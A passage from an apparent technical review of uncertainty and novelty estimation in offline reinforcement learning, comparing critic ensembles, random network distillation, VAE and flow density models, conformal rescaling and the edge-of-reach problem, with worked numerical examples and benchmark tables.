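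All three ensemble methods outscore SPOT, by a total of 61 to 98 points across nine datasets. SPOT and SAC-N are level on medium-replay data, and a third of SAC-N's overall lead comes from the half-cheetah medium-expert dataset, where it scores 107.1 and SPOT scores 86.9.

The uncertainty signal may account for only part of these differences. SPOT trained for a million steps, while SAC-N and SAC-RND trained for three million. When tuning, Wu and colleagues tried up to six penalty weights per dataset, and Nikulin and colleagues tried 11. Other design choices seem to matter too, since ReBRAC has a higher total than SPOT without estimating uncertainty.

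Even the ranking of SPOT and SAC-N depends on which SAC-N results are used. The table uses the original authors' SAC-N score of 100.3 on hopper's medium dataset, but Upadhyay lists 40.8, from a published benchmark of reimplementations. With that benchmark's scores, SAC-N's total falls to 751.7, below SPOT's, while EDAC's total barely changes, at 836.5.

Averages can also mislead when they cover different tasks. On the 15 datasets they share, RORL averages 85.7 and SAC-RND averages 82.3. Nikulin and colleagues describe SAC-RND's average as 85.2, only slightly behind RORL's, but that figure includes three more datasets on which SAC-RND did well.

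In the mazes, Nikulin and colleagues could not get a score above zero from SAC-N or EDAC. On version 1 of the maze datasets, MSG, the ensemble with independent targets, averaged 83.6 and SAC-RND averaged 76.6. On version 2, SPOT averaged 59.9 in its own tests, almost the same as the 60.9 that Yang and colleagues list for SAC-RND.

### The dispute over random network distillation

RND uses two networks. The first, called the prior, has random weights that never change. The second, the predictor, learns to reproduce the prior's outputs on the recorded pairs. The uncertainty score is the squared distance between their outputs,

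b(s, a) = ‖f(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²,

where f is the predictor and f̄ the prior. The predictor has had no practice on unfamiliar pairs, so its error there should be large. The prior's outputs contain no noise, so a large error cannot come from randomness in the targets.

Rezaeifar and colleagues chose a VAE over RND because RND did poorly at separating recorded actions from altered ones. But when Nikulin and colleagues repeated the experiment on the same walker2d data, using random actions and noisy versions of recorded ones, RND separated the recorded actions from the other two kinds about as well as 25 trained critics did.

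The one difference Nikulin and colleagues found in the published code was that Rezaeifar and colleagues' predictor had two fewer layers than the prior, so it may have been too small to match the prior even on recorded pairs. They could not confirm this explanation because the published paper does not list its final settings. They also saw the opposite problem, where a predictor larger than the prior sometimes matched it on unfamiliar pairs too.

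Good separation did not produce good policies. Nikulin and colleagues added a simple version of RND to soft actor-critic, and the combination scored below CQL and SAC-N on the hopper and walker2d datasets they tried. To find out why, they removed the critics and trained the policy mainly to minimise the penalty, keeping the usual entropy bonus. The recorded actions have the lowest penalties, so the policy should have learned to copy them. With most designs of the prior it did not, and its actions sometimes moved further from the data.

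As an extreme example, suppose a penalty is 0 within 0.1 of a recorded action and 1 everywhere else. It separates the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so a policy that starts outside the familiar region gets no signal about which way to move. A penalty for training a policy therefore needs a useful slope as well as a good ranking and the right size.

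The design that worked uses the state to rescale and shift the prior's internal features of the action, so that h becomes γ(s)h + β(s), where γ and β are outputs of a small network. In a toy problem with four states and two-dimensional actions, this prior gave smooth gradients that pointed towards the recorded actions from everywhere. A prior that took the state and action together as input gave noisy gradients that were useful only close to the data. The predictor's design also mattered. Four ways of combining state and action in the predictor gave average scores from 67.3 to 99.9 across six hopper and walker2d datasets.

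RND takes only slightly less time than a small ensemble. In the timings above, SAC-RND, which keeps two critics, took 19.6 minutes, compared with 20.5 for ten critics.

### Later single-model rivals

RND has no built-in relation to the number of samples. Yang and colleagues add one in distributional RND (DRND), which uses several fixed random networks (ten in their experiments). Each time a pair x appears in training, the predictor's target is the output of one of these networks, chosen at random. After n appearances, the best single prediction f(x) is the average of those n targets, which tends to get closer to the mean of all the networks' outputs as n grows.

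Let μ be the mean of the fixed networks' outputs at x and B the mean of their squares. The expected value of f² is B/n + (n − 1)μ²/n, so the expected value of

y = (f² − μ²)/(B − μ²)

is exactly 1/n. For example, if two fixed networks output 1 and 3, then μ = 2 and B = 5. After one appearance f is 1 or 3, so y is −3 or 5, with an average of 1. After four appearances the average is 1/4.

The estimate is right on average but very noisy for rare pairs, where an agent most needs it. It can also be negative, which is a problem because the method takes its square root to estimate 1/√n. Yang and colleagues therefore combine it with the squared distance between f and μ, which is more dependable when n is small.

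In the DRND paper's tests on 100 random two-dimensional datasets, DRND's scores were closer than RND's to being proportional to 1/√n, where n is a data point's count. The average KL divergence was 0.048 for DRND and 0.095 for RND. In the offline tests, DRND averaged 86.0 over 18 locomotion datasets, which is 3.4 points above the score the paper lists for SAC-RND but only 0.8 above the one in SAC-RND's own paper. DRND's additional fixed networks add little computation because they need no training, and DRND ran slightly faster than RND in the DRND paper's timings.

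An epinet is another alternative to a full ensemble. This small network is attached to a large one and takes a random index as an extra input. The spread of the two networks' combined predictions across indices estimates epistemic uncertainty, and only the small network has to run again for each index.

### Why a log density needs conversion

If a policy maximises value minus a penalty, the two must be in the same units. Disagreement between critics has the units of return. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten, the critics' values and their spread should both grow about tenfold, so a penalty of two standard deviations stays in proportion. The log density of a state-action pair does not change with the rewards, so the weight λ on a log-density penalty would have to grow tenfold, unless the algorithm rescales the values, as SPOT does.

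Multiplying negative log density by a constant also doesn't convert it into estimation error. Under the square-root law from earlier, each fall of 1.39 in log density doubles the error but adds only 1.39λ to a penalty of λ times the negative log density.

RND errors have the same problem with units. Nikulin and colleagues divide theirs by a running standard deviation to make their scale more similar across tasks, yet the best penalty weight still ranged from 0.1 to 25 across the locomotion datasets, and from 0.1 to 6 on half-cheetah alone. If the penalty measured the likely error in Q, similar weights should work on most datasets. Nikulin and colleagues estimate that a designer needs to test at least five trained policies in the environment to get a satisfactory one.

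A designer could estimate error from density by grouping held-out transitions by log density and measuring a model's average error in each group. This would express the score in units of error within the range of the data. But the least likely state-action pairs are by definition scarce in the held-out data, so the conversion would have to extrapolate for the actions that most need a penalty. It would also measure one-step prediction error, which can be small when the error in Q is large.

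### One autoregressive model against an ensemble

An ensemble's spread can be in the right units but still be too large or too small. *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl, 2024) tested this on the hopping robot by comparing an ensemble of dynamics models with a single autoregressive model. The autoregressive model predicts the next state one coordinate at a time, using each predicted coordinate as an input for the next, so it can learn relations between coordinates that an ordinary network treats as independent.

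The autoregressive model estimates p(s′|s, a), the distribution of the next state. It is not a VAE, and it does not estimate how common (s, a) is. Its success would show that a single model can have calibrated uncertainty, but not that uncertainty estimated from an input density is calibrated.

Calibration was measured by finding the quantile of each true outcome in its predicted distribution. If the predictions are calibrated, these quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The calibration error is the largest gap between their cumulative distribution and a uniform one (the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic). Both models were then used to compute penalties for the algorithm from Yu and colleagues, which trains a policy on model-generated transitions.

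| Hopper data | Calibration error, one step: autoregressive / ensemble | Ten steps: autoregressive / ensemble | D4RL score: autoregressive / ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | 0.134 / 0.217 | 0.377 / 0.190 | 31.3 / 32.0 |
| medium | 0.056 / 0.233 | 0.112 / 0.143 | 67.0 / 14.1 |
| medium-replay | 0.065 / 0.190 | 0.141 / 0.115 | 70.6 / 29.0 |
| medium-expert | 0.059 / 0.227 | 0.160 / 0.108 | 64.2 / 32.1 |

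If errors were normally distributed and only the predicted standard deviation were wrong, a calibration error of 0.056 would mean that the standard deviation was off by about a quarter, and an error of 0.233 that it was off by a factor of nearly three. The ensemble's predicted distributions were too wide. Benechehab and colleagues suggest that each member's variance is about right, and that treating the members as a mixture adds the variance between their means.

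This could produce an error of that size. Suppose that five members make independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, and that each member predicts this standard deviation correctly. The mixture's variance is then 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 on average, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.34. The error of the members' average prediction has a standard deviation of only 1/√5, or about 0.45, so the mixture's standard deviation is about three times too large.

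The autoregressive model had an advantage only when predicting a single step. When the models predicted ten steps ahead, it was less well calibrated than the ensemble on three of the four datasets. Benechehab and colleagues suggest that rare large errors, which have little effect on one-step training, build up over longer predictions. They also suggest that only one-step errors affect the algorithm that trained the policies, because it learns from one transition at a time.

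Better one-step calibration did not always bring higher returns. On the random data, the ensemble had the worst calibration of three models but the best score. A single ordinary network with an error of 0.146 scored 17.5. Each score averages only three seeds, and the experimenters picked the best policy from each run by its real return. The ensemble's low scores may be specific to this setup, since the authors list a score of 95.4 on the medium data for MOReL, which also uses an ensemble.

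The autoregressive model's standard deviation would penalise harmless randomness, as would the mixture standard deviation of an ensemble. The hopper simulator is deterministic, so it contains no such randomness.

These results are in tension with the common view that ensembles are well calibrated. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, for instance, justifies its ensemble by citing evidence that ensembles give more accurate and better-calibrated estimates than the alternatives, but it does not measure calibration. Ensembles may well be calibrated in some settings and too cautious in others. Benechehab and colleagues measured calibration on held-out transitions from the same datasets, so their result does not show how well either model's uncertainty matches its errors on unfamiliar actions.

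### Conformal rescaling

Conformal prediction, the basis of the alarm threshold in the VAE detector described earlier, can also correct the size of an uncertainty estimate after training. In a common form, a designer divides the absolute prediction error on each held-out example by the predicted standard deviation σ and sorts the ratios. With 99 examples, if the 90th smallest ratio is 2.4, an interval of 2.4σ on either side of a new prediction will contain the true value at least 90 per cent of the time. The guarantee holds whatever the shape of the error distribution, but it does not cover actions that a learned policy prefers and the behaviour policy rarely took, because they do not come from the same distribution as the held-out examples.

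Upadhyay uses a looser version in UNIQ, which trains several estimates of the state value V and measures their spread σ(s). A fifth of the data stays out of training. For each held-out transition, UNIQ computes the mismatch

|r + γV(s′) − V(s)|,

using the average of the value estimates, and takes a high percentile q of these mismatches. The rescaled uncertainty is u(s) = σ(s)/q. A spread of 2 in a task where q = 4 gives u = 0.5, while a spread of 0.2 in a task where q = 0.1 gives u = 2. The second state counts as less certain despite its smaller spread.

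UNIQ then uses u to control how optimistic IQL's value estimates are. IQL learns V with an asymmetric squared error, and raising its parameter τ moves V from the average value of the recorded actions towards the value of the best one. UNIQ lowers τ where u is high, which makes V more conservative there.

Dividing the spread by q makes it more comparable across tasks but leaves the ranking of states within a task unchanged. Upadhyay therefore calls q a global scale factor rather than a guarantee for each state. In an appendix, Upadhyay also argues that u exceeds 1 in at most a chosen share of familiar states. This does not follow, because the conformal guarantee covers the mismatches, not the spread. Suppose three estimates equal V − 5, V and V + 5 in every state, and V fits all held-out transitions to within 1. The spread is then about 4.1 and q is at most 1, so u is above 4 in every familiar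 state.

Random rewards raise the held-out mismatches and therefore q, which lowers u throughout the task. UNIQ would then be less cautious in a noisy environment than in a less noisy one, even if its value estimates disagreed just as much in both.

UNIQ averaged 85.2 on the nine locomotion datasets, compared with 81.6 for IQL. The ablations, run on four datasets with one seed, suggest that the scale of the spread matters. Removing the division by q lowered the score on hopper's medium-replay data from 59.3 to 16.1. The full method scored 101.6 on the same data in the main results, so the ablations may have used a different procedure.

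UNIQ also subtracts the spread, multiplied by a constant κ, from the value in its targets, and κ still needed tuning after rescaling. With κ = 1, UNIQ scored 77.4 on walker2d's medium data but only 13.7 on hopper's medium-replay data, where it scored 58.1 with κ = 0.

The ablation that reduces the ensemble to a single member raises a more basic doubt about whether adapting τ to uncertainty improves performance. With only one member there is no disagreement, so u is zero in every state and τ no longer adapts. This version averaged 59.1, almost the same as the full method's 59.4.

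## When a density model misjudges what is familiar

Rescaling can correct the size of an uncertainty score but not a wrong ranking, and density models sometimes rank foreign inputs above their own training data. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained three kinds of generative model on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. They then scored SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. All three kinds of model, including a VAE, gave the house numbers higher likelihoods than the photographs they had learned from. (The likelihood of an input is the probability or density that a trained model gives it.)

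### Higher likelihoods for foreign images

The most exact figures come from Glow, a normalizing flow, which averaged 3.464 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10's test images and 2.389 on SVHN. Bits per dimension is the negative base-2 log likelihood of an image divided by the number of values in it, so the lower figure means Glow gave SVHN images a higher log likelihood on average. Each image has 3,072 values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image.

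The same reversal occurred when Glow was trained on pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and tested on handwritten digits (MNIST), and when it was trained on celebrity faces and tested on house numbers (SVHN). It did not occur when a model was trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, which received lower likelihoods. The gap was present throughout training, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models barely changed it.

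In *Likelihood Regret*, Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020) measured how badly this affects detection with a VAE trained on CIFAR-10. Its likelihoods had an AUROC of 0.193 for detecting SVHN and 0.008 for MNIST, far worse than random scoring. Reversing the score would not solve the problem, because the original score detected random noise perfectly.

### Simple inputs and typical inputs

Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the reversal to variance, because SVHN's pixel values have roughly the same averages as CIFAR-10's but vary less, so its images fall within CIFAR-10's range. Consistent with this explanation, moving either dataset's pixels towards mid-grey raised its likelihood, and single-colour images had the highest likelihoods.

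A perfectly fitted normal distribution can also assign higher density to foreign inputs than to familiar ones, even without images or thousands of dimensions. Suppose that familiar inputs have D independent coordinates with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that foreign inputs differ only in having a standard deviation of 0.5. Apart from a constant, each coordinate adds −0.5 to the average log density of a familiar input and −0.125 to that of a foreign one, so foreign inputs score 0.375D higher on average. For a half-cheetah state-action pair, which has 23 coordinates, the difference is 8.6 and the AUROC is below 0.01.

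*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) explains the paradox through volume. The probability of a region is its density times its volume, and in many dimensions there is very little volume near the centre. Draws from a standard normal distribution in D dimensions land about √D from the centre. For D = 23, that distance is 4.8, and fewer than two draws in a trillion fall within a distance of 1, although the density is highest there. Nearly all draws belong to the typical set, which consists of inputs whose log density is close to the average, so an input can have a high density and still be outside this set.

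Such an input may or may not be dangerous for an agent. If recorded pairs surround it, a value network can interpolate between them, which is usually safer than extrapolating. But a running robot's joint angles repeat in a cycle, and the average of its postures may be one it never adopts. A good density model would give that posture a low score, while a crude one might give it the highest score.

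### Why density depends on the choice of coordinates

Even the true density can give a misleading ranking. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) base their argument in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* on the rule for changing variables. If y is an invertible function of x, the density of y equals the density of x divided by |dy/dx|, so stretching a region lowers its density and squeezing it raises it.

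Let x be uniform on (0, 1), so that its density is 1 everywhere, and let y = x². Then dy/dx = 2x, so the density of y is 1/(2x), which is 5 at x = 0.1 and 0.56 at x = 0.9. Both coordinates contain the same information, but in y the first point looks nine times as familiar as the second.

For example, x could be a robot's speed and y its kinetic energy, up to a constant factor. If the designer records energy and rejects the 2 per cent of the data with the lowest density, the rule rejects the fastest 2 per cent. If the designer records the square root of speed instead, the same rule rejects the slowest 2 per cent. If the designer records speed itself, the density is the same at every value, so it gives no basis for rejecting one speed over another.

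Le Lan and Dinh proved that transforming a single coordinate can give the points almost any ranking by density. In two or more dimensions, a transformation can swap the densities of two chosen points while leaving the distribution unchanged. Typicality tests have the same weakness, since they also rely on log density. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) gives an example in which a change of variables moves the anomalies to where ordinary data are dense, so searching low-density regions cannot find them.

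An ordinary choice of coordinates can change how an exact density ranks states. Changing units preserves the ranking, as explained earlier, but many other choices are non-linear. For example, a designer can describe a two-link arm by its joint angles or by the position of its gripper. Suppose each link is one metre long, the elbow bends only one way, and the recorded joint angles are spread evenly. The density of joint angles is then constant, while the density of gripper positions is proportional to 1/sin θ, where θ is the elbow's angle from straight. The gripper density is 11.5 times as high at 5 degrees as at 90 degrees, a difference of 2.4 in log density.

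A threshold on robot states therefore depends partly on the coordinates the designer uses to describe them. A conditional density p(a|s) is less affected, because changing the state's coordinates multiplies p(s, a) and p(s) by the same factor, which cancels, so only the action's coordinates matter. The prediction gain used to derive pseudo-counts avoids the problem entirely, since it compares two densities at the same point.

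For other scores, the designer needs a reason to prefer one set of coordinates. The square-root law from earlier suggests a reason, because it counts samples in cells of equal size. Density is a better guide to error when equal distances correspond to similar changes in the quantity the agent must predict.

### Weaknesses specific to VAEs

Posterior collapse can make a VAE ignore how coordinates depend on each other. According to *λ-VAE* (2026), the KL term pushes latent coordinates that carry little signal towards the prior and leaves the others active. Collapse is worst with powerful decoders. *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives a condition for complete collapse: the decoder's variance exceeds the variance of the data in their most variable direction.

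In the linear example, that variance is 2.1. If the designer fixed the decoder's variance at 2.5, the decoder would output (0, 0) for every latent value, and the score would depend only on an input's distance from the origin.

| Input | True log density | Score after collapse |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −1.53 | −3.15 |
| (5, 5) | −12.96 | −12.75 |
| (1, −1) | −11.06 | −3.15 |

The collapsed model still recognises an extreme input, but it cannot recognise an unusual combination of ordinary values.

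The same condition suggests a risk for conditional VAEs. SPOT's KL weight may correspond to a decoder variance of 0.25. If it does, and the recorded actions in every state form two equal groups around −0.4 and 0.4, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, the total variance of the actions is 0.17. Because this is below 0.25, the model would collapse and give its highest score to the action 0, which neither group contains. The VAE used by Wu and colleagues probably did not collapse completely, since it did much better than a Gaussian on data from two policies.

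VAEs also separate familiar from foreign inputs by smaller margins than other density models. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, random noise scored 1.86 bits per dimension worse than CIFAR-10 under a VAE, compared with 5.33 under Glow and 6.60 under PixelCNN, which predicts one pixel at a time. They suggest that a VAE's narrow latent space makes it ignore some of the information in an image. Their VAEs also reconstructed foreign images surprisingly well, another case of the blind spot described earlier.

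The encoder's errors lower the ELBO away from the data. This often helps detect unfamiliar inputs, but it is riskier when a policy follows the ELBO's gradient. For example, if a change in the action lowers the log density by 2 but reduces the encoder's error by 5, the ELBO rises by 3, so the penalty pushes the policy towards a less familiar action.

A joint score can also miss an unusual action when the state has many coordinates. Suppose all coordinates are independent and standard normal, and a detector rejects the least likely 2 per cent of state-action pairs. One action coordinate is unusual, and the others have an average squared deviation of 1. If the detector scores only the six action coordinates, it rejects the action once the unusual coordinate is 3.2 standard deviations from its mean. This threshold rises to 4.1 standard deviations when 17 state coordinates are added, and to 5.7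 when 100 are added.

### Optimising a policy against the score

A detector that works on random inputs can fail when a policy searches for high scores, so a low error rate on random actions is weak evidence about the actions a policy will find. Suppose some untried actions have a true log density of −10, an action passes if its estimated log density is above −5, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. A randomly chosen untried action passes only 0.6 per cent of the time, but the chance that at least one passes is 46 per cent among 100 such actions and 99.8 per cent among 1,000. These figures are only illustrative, because a real policy follows gradients instead of testing independent candidates.

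Overestimating an action's density is most dangerous when its value is also overestimated. SPOT's policy favours actions for which Q and the ELBO are both too high, and no new data can correct either error.

Han, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined density scores in offline reinforcement learning in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*. Their algorithm, ACPO, tightens its constraint when the average log density of the policy's actions falls below a target and relaxes it when the average is above. An overestimated density can therefore remove the constraint's protection. If the target is −2 and the true average is −6, but the model estimates −1, ACPO relaxes the constraint when it should tighten it.

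Han and colleagues compared a conditional VAE with a Gaussian model of the recorded actions on nine D4RL locomotion datasets. The two performed similarly on most datasets, but the VAE did markedly worse on walker2d's medium and medium-replay data. To find out why, they added random noise to recorded actions and scored the results. The VAE's log densities did not fall as much as they should have, while the Gaussian gave the noisy actions lower scores.

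This is direct evidence that a VAE can overrate unfamiliar actions in a control task. However, Han and colleagues looked for the cause only after seeing the poor returns. They also didn't optimise their noisy actions against the score, so the test doesn't measure how far a policy can exploit the model. In addition, a Gaussian's log density always falls steeply away from its mean, even where there is another group of recorded actions.

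Other methods try to limit these errors or their effects. *Constrained Policy Optimization with Explicit Behavior Density for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) replaces the VAE with a flow, which removes the gap between the ELBO and the log density. But a model that computes exact densities can still rank inputs badly, as Glow's results on images show. *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026), a method for medical tasks, passes its density penalty through a tanh function. Because tanh is bounded, it limits how much one wrong density can change a reward, but it cannot correct the ranking when the model rates an unfamiliar pair as more familiar than a recorded one.

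### Likelihood ratios and likelihood regret

A likelihood ratio compares a model with a second model of the background:

log p(x) − log p_background(x).

In a common version, the background model learns from randomly perturbed training data. Simple images are likely under both models, so their simplicity no longer raises their score. The ratio also does not depend on the choice of coordinates, because a change of variables multiplies both densities by the same factor. Le Lan and Dinh point out that the designer must still guess how anomalies are distributed. Using density alone is equivalent to using a ratio with a uniform background, so choosing coordinates implicitly makes that guess.

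Xiao and colleagues found that ratios work poorly with VAEs and proposed likelihood regret instead. Their method keeps the decoder fixed and trains the encoder further on the single input being scored. The score is the resulting rise in estimated log likelihood. A large rise means the original encoder handled the input badly, which suggests it had not learned from similar inputs.

The table gives AUROCs for a VAE trained on CIFAR-10. The complexity correction adjusts the likelihood by the length of the image's compressed PNG file. The last column uses the Mahalanobis distance in the latent space.

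| Foreign images | Likelihood | Likelihood regret | Complexity correction | Likelihood ratio | Latent distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.193 | 0.875 | 0.912 | 0.265 | 0.279 |
| Digits (MNIST) | 0.008 | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.792 | 0.027 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 0.494 | 0.691 | 0.624 | 0.632 | 0.527 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.465 | 0.714 | 0.641 | 0.447 | 0.576 |
| Random noise | 1 | 0.994 | 0.032 | 1 | 0.983 |
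| Single colours | 0.258 | 0.974 | 1 | 0.470 | 0.431 |

Likelihood regret is the only repair in the table whose AUROC never falls below 0.5, although it is weak on scenes and faces. The complexity correction fails on noise because the VAE's margin is too small to outweigh the large difference in file size. Likelihood regret depends on keeping the decoder fixed. When Xiao and colleagues optimised both networks for each input, the AUROC for SVHN fell to 0.195, because the VAE could then adapt to any input.

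Regret measures how badly the encoder does at a point, so a rare point can still have low regret. In the linear example, if the encoder returns 3 instead of 4.76 at (5, 5), the regret there is 32.6. But if the encoder happens to be exact at (1, −1), the regret there is zero, even though the point is very unlikely. A policy could therefore exploit unfamiliar actions that the encoder handles well.

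The score is also slow to compute, taking about 0.3 seconds per image, while a robot that acts 20 times a second has 0.05 seconds for each step. Smaller networks would be faster, but using regret as a training penalty would still require a separate optimisation for every action scored.

Another fix is to train several generative models and penalise inputs to which they assign different likelihoods. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) notes the extra computation needed to train multiple networks. This extra computation removes the main reason for using a VAE instead of an ensemble. Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce the good results reported for this method.

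### Typicality tests and learned features

The typicality test from Nalisnick and colleagues averages the negative log likelihood of a batch of inputs and compares it with the average for the training data. It flags the batch if the two averages differ, in either direction, by more than almost all the differences found by resampling held-out data. With a VAE trained on FashionMNIST, the test flagged 37 per cent of MNIST batches of two images and 94 per cent of batches of ten. It wrongly flagged 3 to 4 per cent of familiar batches.

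A monitor could apply this test to ten consecutive steps, but the test assumes its inputs are independent, which consecutive steps are not. The test also fails when familiar and unfamiliar inputs have similar likelihoods. For example, a PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST could not distinguish FashionMNIST from notMNIST, a set of letters, even in batches of 25.

Typicality has another drawback as a penalty on single actions. Suppose a behaviour policy adds independent Gaussian noise to six motor torques. The mean action has the highest density, but only 1.4 per cent of recorded actions lie within one standard deviation of it. A typicality penalty would therefore penalise the mean action more than about 94 per cent of recorded actions, even though removing the noise may be the simplest way to improve the policy.

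Measuring density in a learned feature space can remove irrelevant detail, but it may also remove the detail that marks an input as unfamiliar. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance between features detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537, because the classifier's training had not required it to tell cats from dogs. Keeping only the most useful feature directions raised AUROCs by over 10 percentage points on average in tests with larger classifiers, but the best directions differed between out-of-distribution datasets. A value network could likewise miss differences that did not affect rewards in its training data.

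More recent fixes try to use more than one number. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) observes that the ratio, typicality, complexity and regret scores all reduce the model to one or a few likelihood statistics. Its method keeps the responses from many parts of a model, but it evaluates whole batches, so it is hard to use for single actions. *The Signal in the Noise* converts inputs into the noise from which a flow would generate them, then tests whether that noise has the expected distribution.

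### How far the image results carry

Almost all the evidence for the reversal and its repairs comes from images, while most D4RL tasks use short lists of positions and speeds. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) tested data closer to this form, comparing flows with 13 other detectors on 47 tabular datasets, most with fewer than 100 features. The flows' plain likelihood had the highest average AUROC, 0.858, and the next best method had 0.836.

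Kim and colleagues count a reversal only if most other detectors do better by a clear margin. By that standard, reversals were rare. On one dataset the flow's AUROC was below 0.5, but this did not count because most of the other detectors also scored below 0.5. The criterion is a sensible way to separate a model's faults from the difficulty of the task, but an agent relying on the score would be misled either way.

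Kim and colleagues attribute the good results on tabular data to fewer dimensions and weaker correlations between features. Half-cheetah has about as many dimensions as tabular data, with 23 coordinates, but the joints of a running robot move together, so the coordinates may be strongly correlated. The normal example also shows that 23 dimensions are enough for a complete reversal if the foreign inputs vary less than the familiar ones. Kim and colleagues tested flows, so their results don't cover collapse, loose bounds or the other weaknesses of VAEs.

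The reversals between image datasets are directly relevant to agents that learn from camera images, but they are weak evidence about robots whose state has few coordinates. Whatever the number of dimensions, density depends on the choice of coordinates, and optimising against an imperfect score is dangerous. Han and colleagues found a problem on only two of nine datasets, but their measurements are more relevant to VAEs in low-dimensional control than any image benchmark.

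## When a correct novelty signal still misleads the agent

A density model that correctly ranked every state-action pair by rarity could still lead an agent to choose badly. Rarity in the data is a reason to doubt a value estimate, but it doesn't indicate how large the error is, and the estimates for two equally rare actions can have very different errors.

### Three actions and one penalty

Suppose an agent can choose between three actions. Action A is familiar, and the agent correctly estimates its value as 6. Actions B and C are equally rare. The agent correctly estimates that B is worth 10, but it estimates that C is worth 11 when its true value is 0. A perfect density model gives B and C the same penalty and gives A none.

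Subtracting the same amount from B and C leaves C ahead by 1. The agent therefore chooses C if the penalty is below 5 and A if it is above 5, so no penalty weight makes it choose B. A density threshold has the same limitation, because it either accepts both rare actions or rejects both.

An ensemble can separate B from C if its members disagree more about C. Suppose the standard deviation of their value estimates is 0 for A, 0.2 for B and 3 for C. With a penalty weight of w, B scores 10 − 0.2w and C scores 11 − 3w. B scores higher than C once w exceeds about 0.36, and higher than A until w reaches 20. In the table, the density penalty on each rare action equals the weight.

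| Weight | Density penalty: scores of A, B, C | Choice | Ensemble penalty: scores of A, B, C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6, 9.8, 10.8 | C | 6, 9.96, 10.4 | C |
| 1 | 6, 9, 10 | C | 6, 9.8, 8 | B |
| 4 | 6, 6, 7 | C | 6, 9.2, −1 | B |
| 10 | 6, 0, 1 | A | 6, 8, −19 | B |
| 30 | 6, −20, −19 | A | 6, 4, −79 | A |

The ensemble also fails if all its members make the same mistake about C, as reward models did in some of the language-model experiments described earlier. With a disagreement of 0.2 on both actions, C stays ahead of B at every weight. No weight selects B unless the disagreement on C is above 0.25.

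### Unfamiliar but predictable, familiar but wrong

A model can accurately predict the result of a rare action when a pattern in its data also holds outside the data. In the earlier cart example, the next velocity was the current velocity plus the force of the push, with noise of 0.1. Suppose the data contain 1,000 pushes from rest, spread evenly between −1 and 1. A push of 1.5 lies outside this range, so a good density model flags it. But straight lines fitted to different random samples of these data would disagree by only about 0.009 on the resulting velocity, and they would correctly predict about 1.5. A density penalty would therefore discourage a useful action without good reason.

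The lines agree partly because fitting a line assumes that the pattern is straight. If the motor cannot deliver a force above 1.2, they all still predict 1.5, which is wrong, and the density penalty would be the better guide.

Predictions can also be wrong where data are plentiful, for example because of a hidden variable. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are strong and half are weak, but the records don't include this. A treatment lowers the chance of recovery from 90 to 80 per cent for strong patients and from 40 to 30 per cent for weak ones, and doctors give it only to strong patients. In the records, 80 per cent of treated patients recover, compared with 40 per cent of untreated ones, so an agent learns to treat everyone. The overall recovery rate falls from 60 per cent under the doctors to 55 per cent, while treating nobody would have raised it to 65 per cent. Treating and not treating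 are both common in the records, and networks trained on thousands of patients would agree about the recovery rate for each.

A change in the environment, such as the cart's worn motor, has a similar effect. The model can also be too simple. If the true outcome is x² and the data spread evenly over x from −1 to 1, the best straight line predicts 1/3 everywhere. At x = 0 this prediction is too high by 1/3, and with more data the members of an ensemble of straight lines agree more closely on the wrong answer. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues note in *Biased Dreams* (2026) that agreement indicates a reliable model only if the model has enough capacity to represent the environment.

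### The edge-of-reach problem

Even a perfect model of the environment doesn't guarantee accurate value estimates. Model-based offline methods usually run short simulations, called rollouts, from recorded states, because prediction errors accumulate in longer ones. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) found in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that cutting rollouts short creates a gap in the training data, regardless of how accurate the model is.

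A state is "edge-of-reach" if some policy can reach it at the last step of a rollout but no policy can reach it earlier. Suppose the recorded states are cells 0 to 4 of a corridor, the agent moves at most one cell per step, and rollouts last three steps. The agent can reach cells 5 and 6 before the last step, but it can reach cell 7 only at the last step. Cell 7 therefore appears in the training data as a next state s′ but never as a state s from which the agent acts. Its estimated value is used in the targets for other states, but no update ever corrects it.

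If that value happens to start at 50, with γ = 0.9 and no rewards, the values of stepping forward from cells 6, 5 and 4 become 45, 40.5 and 36.45. The same mistake occurred with the untried jump in the three-state example, but here an unvisited state causes it instead of an unrecorded action.

To test whether this happens in practice, Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the real simulator and kept the short rollouts. Any penalty for model uncertainty is then zero, so all methods that rely on such a penalty become the same algorithm. The table gives total D4RL scores over the medium, medium-replay and medium-expert datasets. MOBILE penalises disagreement between dynamics models about the value of the next state. Sims and colleagues propose Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL) as a remedy.

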